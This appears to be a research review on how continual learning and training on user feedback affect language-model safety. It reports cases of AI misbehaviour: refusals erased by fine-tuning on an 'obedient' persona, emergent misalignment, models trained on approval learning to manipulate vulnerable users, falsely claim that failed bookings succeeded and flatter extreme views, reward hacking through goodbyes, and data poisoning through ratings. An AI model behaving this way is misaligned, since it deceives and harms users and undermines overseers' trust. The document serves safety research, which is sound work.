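Like forgotten facts, lost refusals may survive in the weights. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat, which at first refused everything in a standard set of harmful requests. They trained it for ten passes on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it for ten passes on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model, and the score rose to about 99%.

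Safety training typically involves more than 100,000 examples, and Zheng and colleagues thought it implausible that ten could erase its results. They concluded that the model had kept the knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task.

Zheng and colleagues' best evidence comes from a model trained on invented biographies. It learned facts about 100,000 people and how to answer questions about them, and was then trained on 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. To see what remained, the researchers briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Even copies taken at the end of training on the new people scored 96%. The retraining could not have supplied the other half's birthdays and employers, so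 these facts must still have been in the weights.

The recovery of refusals is harder to interpret, because a pretrained model can probably recognise many dangerous requests and might learn to refuse them from ten examples even without safety training. Giving the same ten examples to a model that had never had safety training would test this. A model that refused everything would also score 100% on harmful requests. The result is therefore good evidence that the model could still recognise the requests, but weaker evidence that it had kept all its earlier judgements about what to refuse.

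*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) makes suppression more plausible. It examines models whose weights were edited to steer their behaviour by pushing their activations in a chosen direction. It reports that later fine-tuning could substantially reverse the change in behaviour while reversing only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%. The fine-tuning had changed the weights in other ways that counteracted the edit.

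Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to doubt very fast recoveries. They repeatedly made models misaligned and then realigned them. The realignment looked rapid, but the apparent speed largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. They studied broad misbehaviour, not the ten-example recovery of refusals, but refusals also tend to be much shorter than detailed harmful answers, so a convincing test of that recovery would need to control for length too.

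Whether a refusal was erased or suppressed makes no difference to someone who receives dangerous instructions, but it matters to the developer, who may be able to restore a suppressed refusal with little training after noticing the loss. The same experiment shows that removing the refusals can take just as little training. It doesn't show that the ten examples would have this effect if they were mixed into thousands of ordinary conversations, because the model was trained on those examples alone.

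### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this with insecure code and other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers to open-ended questions from 0% to 40.7%. That model is much larger than those in the studies of refusals.

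Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including rank-1 LoRA. But a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found misalignment that was consistent across random seeds in only 2 of 12 openly available models, mostly at the largest sizes. Rao and colleagues also reproduced the effect, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. These findings are compatible if many models can show the effect but few show it reliably.

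Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that scores for identical answers shift substantially with the choice of judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. The usual score also does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper therefore compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. It also reports refusals separately, because a model can comply with harmful requests more often without giving malicious answers to innocent ones.

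How much a model misbehaves after narrow fine-tuning varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong examples of models that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that strengthening certain internal features increases the misbehaviour and weakening them reduces it. It also cites other work in which fine-tuning reused mechanisms that the model already had.

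A coding assistant that learned from its users could develop this problem if they regularly accepted insecure suggestions, although most of its data would be less one-sided. Mixing in good examples may not be enough to prevent it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that used a mixture of secure and insecure code with the small model Gemma-2 2B. Removing the half of the data closest to features for toxic content reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. The original description did not give the total number of answers, so the rate of misalignment that remained is unclear.

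Repairs can also suppress misalignment without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three mitigations used in production reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared only in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, stopping training early removed the misalignment from one model but only hid it in another. A developer who repaired a deployed learner and retested it with the usual questions could miss the remaining misalignment.

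### The refusal direction and other internal features

Looking inside the model could reveal changes that don't show in its answers, if the features researchers find in one checkpoint still mean the same thing in the next. Refusal is a natural test case because Arditi and colleagues found that in 13 open models it depended largely on a single direction in the space of activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer.

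Ruellan and Benavides-Prado located this direction again after every stage. At one layer, they averaged the activations over 112 harmful prompts and subtracted the average over 112 harmless ones. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives the refusal direction $\hat r$. To remove it, they subtracted from every activation $x$ the part that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

If refusals depend on this direction, removing it should make most of them disappear. They tested this on 60 further harmful prompts. The table converts their similarity measure into approximate angles, where 0° means the direction has not turned.

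| Training | Mistral: turn from original | Mistral: refusals removed | Llama: turn from original | Llama: refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0° | 42% | 0° | 69% |
| Tasks only | 43° | none (they increased) | 27° | 65% |
| Tasks and stored answers | 44° | 19% | 34° | 6% |
| Tasks and matched outputs | 13° | 32% | 6° | 71% |
| Tasks and both | 16° | 30% | 7° | 54% |

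In Mistral, the direction turned by about the same angle whether training raised the attack success rate to 69.6% or cut it to 1.0%. Matching the outputs kept the direction close to the original, but the original model was not very safe. In Llama, matching preserved both the direction and a low attack success rate. After training on stored answers, however, Llama refused all 60 test prompts, and removing the direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals. A developer who treated a change in the direction as a sign of danger would have flagged this model even though it was refusing more than ever.

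Part of the difference between the models existed before any fine-tuning, since removing the direction already had a smaller effect on Mistral. The rest has no established explanation. Llama's refusals may have come to depend on another direction, another layer or several directions together. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado examined only one layer in each model.

Other features have survived fine-tuning better, even when it drastically changed the model's behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that an honesty direction taken from the aligned version of the Llama model still worked in the version trained on risky financial advice. Steering the misaligned model along this direction raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, higher than the aligned version's score, and reduced its share of misaligned answers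 from 40.7% to between 20% and 25%.

The evidence from probes, which are small classifiers that read a piece of information from a model's activations, is similar but less reassuring. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews evidence that probes and other tools built on a base model often work on its fine-tuned version, with exceptions. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe during reinforcement learning on code, and its score fell steadily from 0.864 to 0.714. With a new probe trained at each checkpoint, the score fell only to 0.792. Refitting avoided about half of the loss, which suggests that a monitoring tool for a model that keeps learning would need to be refitted regularly on fresh labelled data.

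Whether a feature counts as new can depend on the method. The crosscoder, a tool for comparing checkpoints, learns a shared dictionary of features for two models and marks those that only one of them uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which one version of the crosscoder's training objective encouraged these single-model features, while a crosscoder trained with another version found none.

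### Extending short sequences to deployment

Averaging over the six task orders gives a rough check on whether damage to refusals accumulates across stages. Each task occupies each position in two of the orders, so the average separates the effect of the number of stages from the effect of the tasks.

| Average attack success rate | Before | After one stage | After two stages | After three stages |
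|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

In both models, the first stage did the most damage. Supporters of the continuity view would be reassured if later stages continued to do less, but three stages are too few to show whether they would. If Llama's rate kept rising by 3.8 points per stage, as it did in the third, it would pass 90% after another 15 stages. If each increase were instead about 0.6 times the previous one, as the third was, the rate would level off below 40%.

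Counting stages also understates how much training took place. The models went through thousands of small updates (2,808 across the three stages without replay, each on 16 examples), but not thousands of changes in the data. Unlike in deployment, they also saw each example three times, and the step size shrank towards the end of every stage.

Ordinary code and German summaries weakened refusals in these experiments, so harm is possible without any malicious data, and a developer has no reason to assume that ordinary conversations would leave refusals intact. The experiments can't show how fast refusals would weaken with real users, whose data might be gentler or far more damaging, or how well the protections would last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured over-refusal only before the first stage and after the last, so it is unknown whether the extra refusals build up with each stage.

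A company could keep matching the original outputs indefinitely, because the method needs only a few hundred stored prompts and the original model's scores on them. This would keep a deployed learner's behavior close to that of the checkpoint evaluators tested, at least for requests like the stored ones. But users who rewarded the model for complying would push it away from that behavior at every update. Among these studies, Alssum and colleagues' experiments with poisoned data come closest to testing this conflict, but the harmful share of the data was fixed in advance and did not grow as the model became more compliant.

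## Experiments with hundreds or thousands of successive updates

The longest experiments on successive updates test whether a network can still learn after thousands of tasks, or whether a language model still works after thousands of edits to single facts. They don't test whether refusals weaken. Several of the failures appeared only after the point where most fine-tuning studies stop.

### Thousands of pairs of images

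*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, provides the best-known evidence. In each task, a small network had to tell apart two classes of photographs, such as cats and houses, drawn from 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection. The network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, and the network never had to return to an old one, so a fall in accuracy meant it had become worse at learning.

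On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, after six million updates, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which learns no internal features. At some step sizes, accuracy rose over the first tasks before it fell.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five classes of photographs, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The experienced network was more accurate at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and its accuracy was 5% lower by the end. Anyone who stopped after the first few of the 20 stages would have concluded that earlier training helped. All the earlier images stayed in the training data, so even complete replay does not prevent this kind of loss.

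Dohare and colleagues also found loss of plasticity without hard boundaries between tasks, though they used a network with only five hidden units and a simple problem whose inputs changed slowly, one bit at a time. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. The floor never changed, but the robot's own behaviour kept changing the data it learned from, as a deployed model's would. The robot improved for about three million time steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed at every attempt.

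### Inactive units, large weights and low rank

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that were losing plasticity. Some units gave an output of zero for every input. The gradient for such a unit is also zero, so training no longer changes its incoming weights. In a long series of tasks with handwritten digits, up to 25% of the units had died in this way after 800 tasks. The remaining weights grew, which often slows learning. The units also became more alike, which lowered the effective rank of each layer:

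$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the layer's activity that lies along its $k$-th independent direction. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, and the network has few different features to build on when learning the next task.

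These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, left all three measures about the same as in ordinary training but made that loss worse.

The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, resets units that the network hardly uses. For each unit $i$, the training program keeps a running score

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

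where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. Every so often, the program gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network has learned, and protects the unit from another reset for a fixed number of updates. In the last layer of the 18-layer network, which has 512 units, this meant about one reset every 200 updates.

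Resetting units eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 18-layer network and gave the best results on the pairs of images. Dohare and colleagues conclude that only continually adding randomness keeps a network plastic indefinitely. Their results are a little less clear-cut, because a plain penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, kept the network improving over at least 5,000 pairs. On the handwritten digits, though, the penalty reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

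### Language models on a cycle of eight languages

All of these networks are much smaller than a language model, and Dohare and colleagues thought a systematic study of large ones would cost too much. One of them, Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, has since led a smaller study at the company Zyphra, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). The researchers used models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting their vocabulary tables. Each model started from random weights and trained on five billion tokens (pieces of text) in English, then in Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. The cycle then began again with fresh text, for up to 48 rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a copy of the model on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and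 discarded it.

Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse right after the first round, while the 83-million-weight model improved until the seventh. The effect was small, far short of the fall to the level of a linear network, and differences in how much each language helped with Vietnamese often obscured it.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the moment when further training stopped helping and began to hurt:

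$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

$T$ is the number of five-billion-token blocks and $P$ the number of weights. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by about 77%. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion weights, and about nine trillion tokens for one with seven billion. Both figures are extrapolations well beyond the largest model in the study. Onset is also mild, since it is the point at which the model learns Vietnamese best. For the 27-million-weight model, the formula puts onset at about 90 billion tokens, but the model kept learning at least as well as it had after the first round until 320 billion.

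Tests on larger models are scarce. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite Springer and others, who found that models with a billion weights responded less well to fine-tuning after pretraining on more than two trillion tokens. Models with seven billion weights showed no consistent loss after two trillion tokens. This is the most relevant negative result so far, although by the formula's estimate that training was too short to reveal a loss. Cho and others tested models with more than a billion weights, but on only eight tasks, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues consider too few.

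Differences in step size may also explain part of the delay that the formula attributes to model size. The researchers used a step size of 0.003 for the smallest model, 0.001 for the largest, and values in between for the rest, so the larger models took smaller steps.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on a shuffled mixture of all eight languages. The 27-million-weight model fell below its first measurement after 475 billion tokens of mixed data, compared with 320 billion when it trained on one language at a time. The comparison is rough because the first measurement came after five billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other, but it suggests that interleaving many users' data might slow the loss without preventing it.

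This result unexpectedly supports the continuity view, because if ordinary training on shuffled text also reduces plasticity, the loss does not begin with deployment. By the formula, a seven-billion-weight model pretrained on more than nine trillion tokens would have passed the onset before anyone used it. Training on users' conversations would then add relatively little, since a company that trained on 100 million tokens of conversation a day would need about 49 years to get through 1.8 trillion. This assumes that the amount of text matters more than the number of times its subject changes, which the experiment did not test separately.

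### Changing one fact at a time

Model editing corrects a single fact by calculating a small change to selected weights instead of running ordinary training. Lifelong model editing does this repeatedly on the same model. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes each step as a function that takes the latest model, a question and a new answer, and returns the next model. This function has the same form as the update equation, and the sequences of edits are far longer than the twenty invented facts that O'Neill and colleagues taught to Qwen3-4B.

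Older methods failed after relatively few edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made successive edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They tested ROME, which changes one layer, and MEMIT, which spreads each change over several. With ROME, nearly every edit succeeded until some point between the 100th and the 1,000th. The model then abruptly lost most of its earlier edits, failed at ordinary language tasks and could no longer be edited to add new facts. With MEMIT, the collapse began after about 1,400 edits.

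The two collapses look alike but have different causes. ROME's collapse came from single "disabling edits", which broke the model even when they were the first edit made. On average, they moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits. A longer sequence is more likely to contain one. If one edit in 500 were disabling, the chance of encountering one would be 2% in ten edits and 86% in 1,000. A developer could find such edits by trying each one on a fresh copy of the model, so they pose no problem for the continuity view.

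With MEMIT, the edit that triggered the collapse did not cause one when it was applied first. Earlier edits had gradually made the model fragile, which tests of single edits could not have revealed. Even a run of 1,000 edits would have shown only gradual forgetting. This is strong evidence that a long sequence of edits can fail in a way that short ones don't predict, but the result may not carry over to fine-tuning. When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli fine-tuned a single layer on the same kind of facts and limited how far its weights could move, the model forgot earlier edits quickly but never collapsed all at once.

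Newer editing methods keep working through many more edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares its own method with four others on LLaMA-3. The table shows each method's average score, out of 1, for recalling the edited facts, answering rephrased questions, and leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

| Method | Average after 7,000 edits | Average after 15,000 edits | Rephrased questions after 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
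| MEMIT | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |
| AlphaEdit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| WISE | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| GRACE | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| MEMOIR | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

GRACE recalled 99% of the edited facts after 15,000 edits, but mostly when the questions kept their original wording. Even tests with rephrased questions may overstate how well these methods work, because the facts came from zsRE, a collection of questions and answers. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that after a successful edit in this format, a model failed to produce the new fact about 70% of the time when it had to complete a sentence instead of answering a question.

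*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,000 edits with no loss on other tasks. It attributes earlier failures to overfitting and to disproportionate growth of the edited weights, which made the edited layers dominate the model's output. Its method stops each edit earlier and limits the size of the weights, much like the penalty that helped Dohare and colleagues' networks. *UltraEdit* (2025) claims high accuracy after up to two million edits.

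Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, explain why UltraEdit and some similar methods last. For each edit, the program records the input to the layer it will change and the gradient at that layer's output. It then rescales every number $z$ in this record:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation over the edits so far. Without this step, performance collapsed. With it, the second half of a sequence went better if the first half had come before it than if editing started in the middle. Early edits improve the estimates of $m$ and $\sigma$, and the better estimates make later updates safer. In this case, the sequence became more stable as it grew longer, the opposite of what the novelty view would lead one to fear.

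Ma and colleagues' experiment made 20,000 edits in only 200 updates, because the program changed 100 facts at a time. Their proof that updates stay small and interfere little assumes independent draws from one distribution, as the guarantees for linear regression did, so it may not hold when users react to the model. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) maintain that methods that edit weights still struggle with stability over long sequences. They prefer to retrieve the new fact and suppress the old answer as the model writes.

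### Tuning that hides later failures

Every learning method has settings that the researcher must choose, such as the step size. Researchers usually try many combinations over the full length of the experiment and report the best. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can do this for a system that will run indefinitely. They propose choosing the settings on a small first part of the run, then keeping them fixed for the rest.

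They tried this with small reinforcement learning agents. In one game, an agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and every 10,000 steps they swapped two of the agent's inputs. The run lasted ten million steps, and they tuned the agent's settings on the first 100,000. Those steps already included ten swaps, but performance still collapsed later. It also collapsed when an agent had to balance a pole under rules that never changed. In general, agents tuned on only a short early part of the run could learn faster at first than agents tuned on the whole run, but then deteriorated. For the catching game, short tuning gave a step size of 0.001, and tuning on the whole run gave 0.0001.

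A short experiment can favor a setting that does worse over a longer run. Suppose that with one setting the error starts at 10% and grows by 0.01 percentage points per stage, while with another it stays at 12%. After ten stages, the first setting looks better, with an error of 10.1%. After 200 stages, the second setting overtakes it, and by stage 1,000 the first setting's error has reached 20%.

This objection applies to studies with three to ten fine-tuning stages if the researchers chose their settings by looking at the final results. Those settings suit a sequence of that length but may be wrong for a longer one. The same is true of methods for preserving a model's refusals, which researchers have compared over a handful of stages. Tuning on the first stage alone could partly answer the objection, but results from ten stages would still be weak evidence of what happens at the thousandth.

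In the 2025 version of the paper, *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, all the algorithms looked equally good when tuned on the whole run. Those designed for continual learning performed better only when tuning was limited. Conventional tuning can therefore hide a good remedy's benefit as well as a bad method's failure.

The criticism also applies to some of the evidence for loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues chose the settings for their remedies by average accuracy over all 5,000 pairs of images, so their claim that plasticity lasts "apparently indefinitely" rests on a run for which they had tuned the methods. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues come closer to the proposed standard, because they chose step sizes on five billion tokens of English, about 0.3% of their longest possible run. But a smaller step size, chosen for a long run, might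 have postponed the loss of plasticity.

### Pretraining, scale, smaller steps and resets

Supporters of the continuity view can point out that pretraining already involves long sequences of updates. The formula predicts trouble for a billion-weight model at 360 blocks, or about 3.4 million updates, yet a model pretrained on that scale can still learn from fine-tuning. A large number of updates therefore does not by itself ruin a model. However, developers shuffle pretraining data and usually lower the step size towards the end, and the mixed-language experiment suggests that even shuffled training would eventually do some harm at a constant step size.

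Of these replies, the appeal to scale has been tested most directly in language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that larger models lost plasticity later, but models of every size they tested lost some. Their largest model was less than a tenth the size of the small chat models in most fine-tuning studies, and it is unknown whether the loss would ever matter in a model hundreds of times larger. Scale explains less of the progress in model editing, because better methods raised the number of edits from hundreds to many thousands in models of similar size.

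Smaller steps have been tested properly only in small networks. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on the pairs of images with step sizes of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and it lost plasticity with all three. Mesbahi and colleagues' results suggest that smaller steps can at least postpone a collapse. Both findings are relevant to deployment because the tasks kept changing or the agent influenced its own data. But nobody has repeated the comparison in a language model over a similarly long run.

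Resetting little-used units also worked in small networks, but its effect on large language models is uncertain. In one of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive, which makes resets look promising. But in the 12-million-weight model, which had one of the most severe losses, learning continued to get worse after the fifth round even though the share of inactive units did not increase, so resets would probably not have been enough. The remedies that Mesbahi and colleagues tried also had inconsistent effects. A penalty for moving away from the initial weights worked best in one simulated world but made matters worse for a walking robot.

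A developer can also reset the whole model. According to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to add a large amount of new material is to discard the old network and train a new one on all the data, though this can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Returning to the tested checkpoint every month and retraining on the accumulated conversations would be cheaper. It would undo the kind of accumulated changes that destroyed GPT-J after 1,400 edits, but it would not restore any plasticity the model had already lost in pretraining. It would also turn deployment-time learning back into a fine-tuning stage with a known starting point, the case the continuity view describes best.

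## Experiments in which users' reactions are the training signal

During deployment, users instead of researchers would supply the training data, but "user-driven" can mean several things. Users may choose the topics by asking about whatever they need. Their approval may serve as the reward, so that training favours whatever they like. Some may also deliberately try to steer the model towards false claims or harmful behaviour. A system can have any one of these features without the others, and fine-tuning research doesn't cover them equally well.

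### Topics that users choose

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained four small models on conversations that real people had held with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their method treats the user's next message as a comment on the answer before it. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The training program then computes the probability of each piece of the original answer twice, without the complaint ($p$) and with it ($p'$). The learning signal for that piece is

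$$A = \ln\frac{p'}{p}$$

If the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.5 to 0.05, $A$ is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in future. If the next message is about something else, $p'$ is close to $p$ and training barely changes the model.

The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on standard tests. The selected conversations came from the roughly 3% in which users gave some kind of feedback.

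| Training data | Quality of answers | Following instructions | Hard maths and coding | Academic knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| 14,000 selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| 14,000 random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |

Even using unselected conversations for training did little damage. The training method mattered much more. Teaching the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers cut its answer-quality score from 37.9 to 18.9.

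This result fits the continuity view well. The conversations had already been recorded with other models, so the training was ordinary fine-tuning on unusually messy data. For the same reason, the result doesn't show how the topics of conversation would change once people had reacted to the new model, which is the problem performative prediction addresses. The main tests measured usefulness and knowledge, but not whether the model still refused harmful requests.

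### Approval as the reward

The best-known experiment on approval is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings. They built four environments in which users' approval could be misleading.

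| Environment | Why approval misleads | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Some users like to hear a harmful wish supported | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | Users can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk users out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying cigarettes | Users who take the step enjoy it at first and then rate the conversation higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
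| Political questions | Users like agreement | To agree with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved acceptably in nearly all cases outside the last two environments. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user would reward harmful advice about personal problems, so they made only some users susceptible and described them to the model as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on the word "gullible" or anything like it, because the model could pick up other differences between the two groups.

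A simplified calculation shows why the model would treat people differently. Suppose the 98% approve only of good advice and the 2% only of harmful advice. A model that gives everyone good advice earns 98% approval, one that gives everyone harmful advice earns 2%, and one that gives each group the advice it approves of earns 100%. A company that tracked only average approval would see a two-point gain and would not detect the harmful advice.

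Random checks would not help much either. If 1% of a chatbot's conversations concern personal problems and 2% of those involve a susceptible user, an auditor who reads 1,000 conversations has about an 18% chance of reading at least one with such a user. Williams and colleagues also gave their models standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The models often scored no worse than they had before training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they scored the same as before.

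This experiment gives some support to each of the two views. Each round was a fine-tuning stage that ended with a checkpoint, and the harm appeared within a few rounds, so it required neither unbounded updates nor constant interleaving. Researchers also already knew that models exploit paid raters' errors. But a paid rater usually judges text that reveals nothing about the rater, so a model can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With users, the model can infer whom it is talking to from their own messages, which makes targeting possible. The crowdworkers who both talked to Anthropic's models and rated them in 2022 were an exception, and Williams and colleagues consider that arrangement closer to their own.

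The experiment shows that this training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would. The researchers used no real users and designed the environments to reward manipulation. They call the environment with risky advice unrealistic.

### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, used the hearts that real users can attach to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a network, called a reward model, to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They used it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to train versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They then assigned users at random to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

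| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.72% | none |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original and scored somewhat lower on safety.

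This was reward hacking by a large model with real users, and it was mild and easy to spot. Hearts are so rare that the 28% gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million prompts. Most of the change was in tone. Han and colleagues saw the largest gains in role play, relationship support and companionship, which are also the conversations in which Williams and colleagues' model did the most damage to dependent people. But the Meta study reports averages over users, so it can't show whether a small group fared worse.

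It also covers only one round of training. The data came from earlier versions of the chatbot, and the researchers did not train another model on reactions to the cheerful one. A second round might have corrected the problem if users had tired of the goodbyes and stopped rewarding them. But if the users who disliked the goodbyes had left, those who remained would have rewarded them more.

### The student, the assistant and the teacher

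Weight updates from a live conversation are closer to what deployment would involve. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model serves users while a separate program trains it on their replies. A judge model reads each reply and assigns a reward of 1, 0 or −1 based on whether the user seemed satisfied. If the reply also says what should have been different, the judge turns that correction into a short hint. The training program then moves the model towards the answer it would have given with the hint in its prompt.

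Another language model played the users. One was a student who had the model do math homework and did not want the answers to look as if an AI had written them. The student objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed results. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions passed before the model's first reply met the student's wishes three times in a row.

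| Method | Student is the only user | All three share the model |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the weights | 19.2 | 11.6 |
| Notes, using the memory system Mem0 | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| Notes, using the memory system Cognee | 15.6 | 14.6 |

Notes worked faster than changing the weights when the student used the model alone. When the student shared it with the people who marked the homework, changing the weights was faster, perhaps because the users' three preferences are related, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or because a shared model has more data to learn from. The shared model learned both to disguise the student's homework and to help the people marking it.

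In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues cite the student as arguably an existing example of a learning agent in an environment with poor incentives. The incentive is certainly poor, but the model learned to write without bold text and lists, and a student who merely disliked that formatting would have rewarded the same answers. Wang and colleagues measured how fast the model adapted, and their main experiments did not test whether it became more willing to deceive anyone. One could test this inexpensively by training two copies of the model on the same formatting, with an honest reason for one and a dishonest reason for the other, and comparing their behaviour on unrelated questions.

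Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained on simulated users' replies as they arrived. For a user who liked short, casual writing, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the user's taste was reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new one. Another model learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 500 exchanges each, and kept the earlier ones, so forgetting was not a problem at this scale. The easy reversal is less reassuring, because a model that gives up one learned habit so readily might give up others.

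### One user's ratings and everyone's model

Deliberate steering has the longest history in fine-tuning research, where it is called data poisoning. Much of that work assumes an attacker who can insert finished training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a less powerful attacker, an ordinary user who could write prompts and rate the answers but could not write the answers. The researchers mixed this user's ratings with a larger number of ordinary ones and fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on all of them.

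The model's behavior then changed for all users. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it picked the false one 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. The attack had a similar effect with false financial news, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Adding honest ratings gave little protection, because the attack's success depended much more on the number of malicious ratings than on their share. With 100 times as many honest ratings as malicious ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without an attack.

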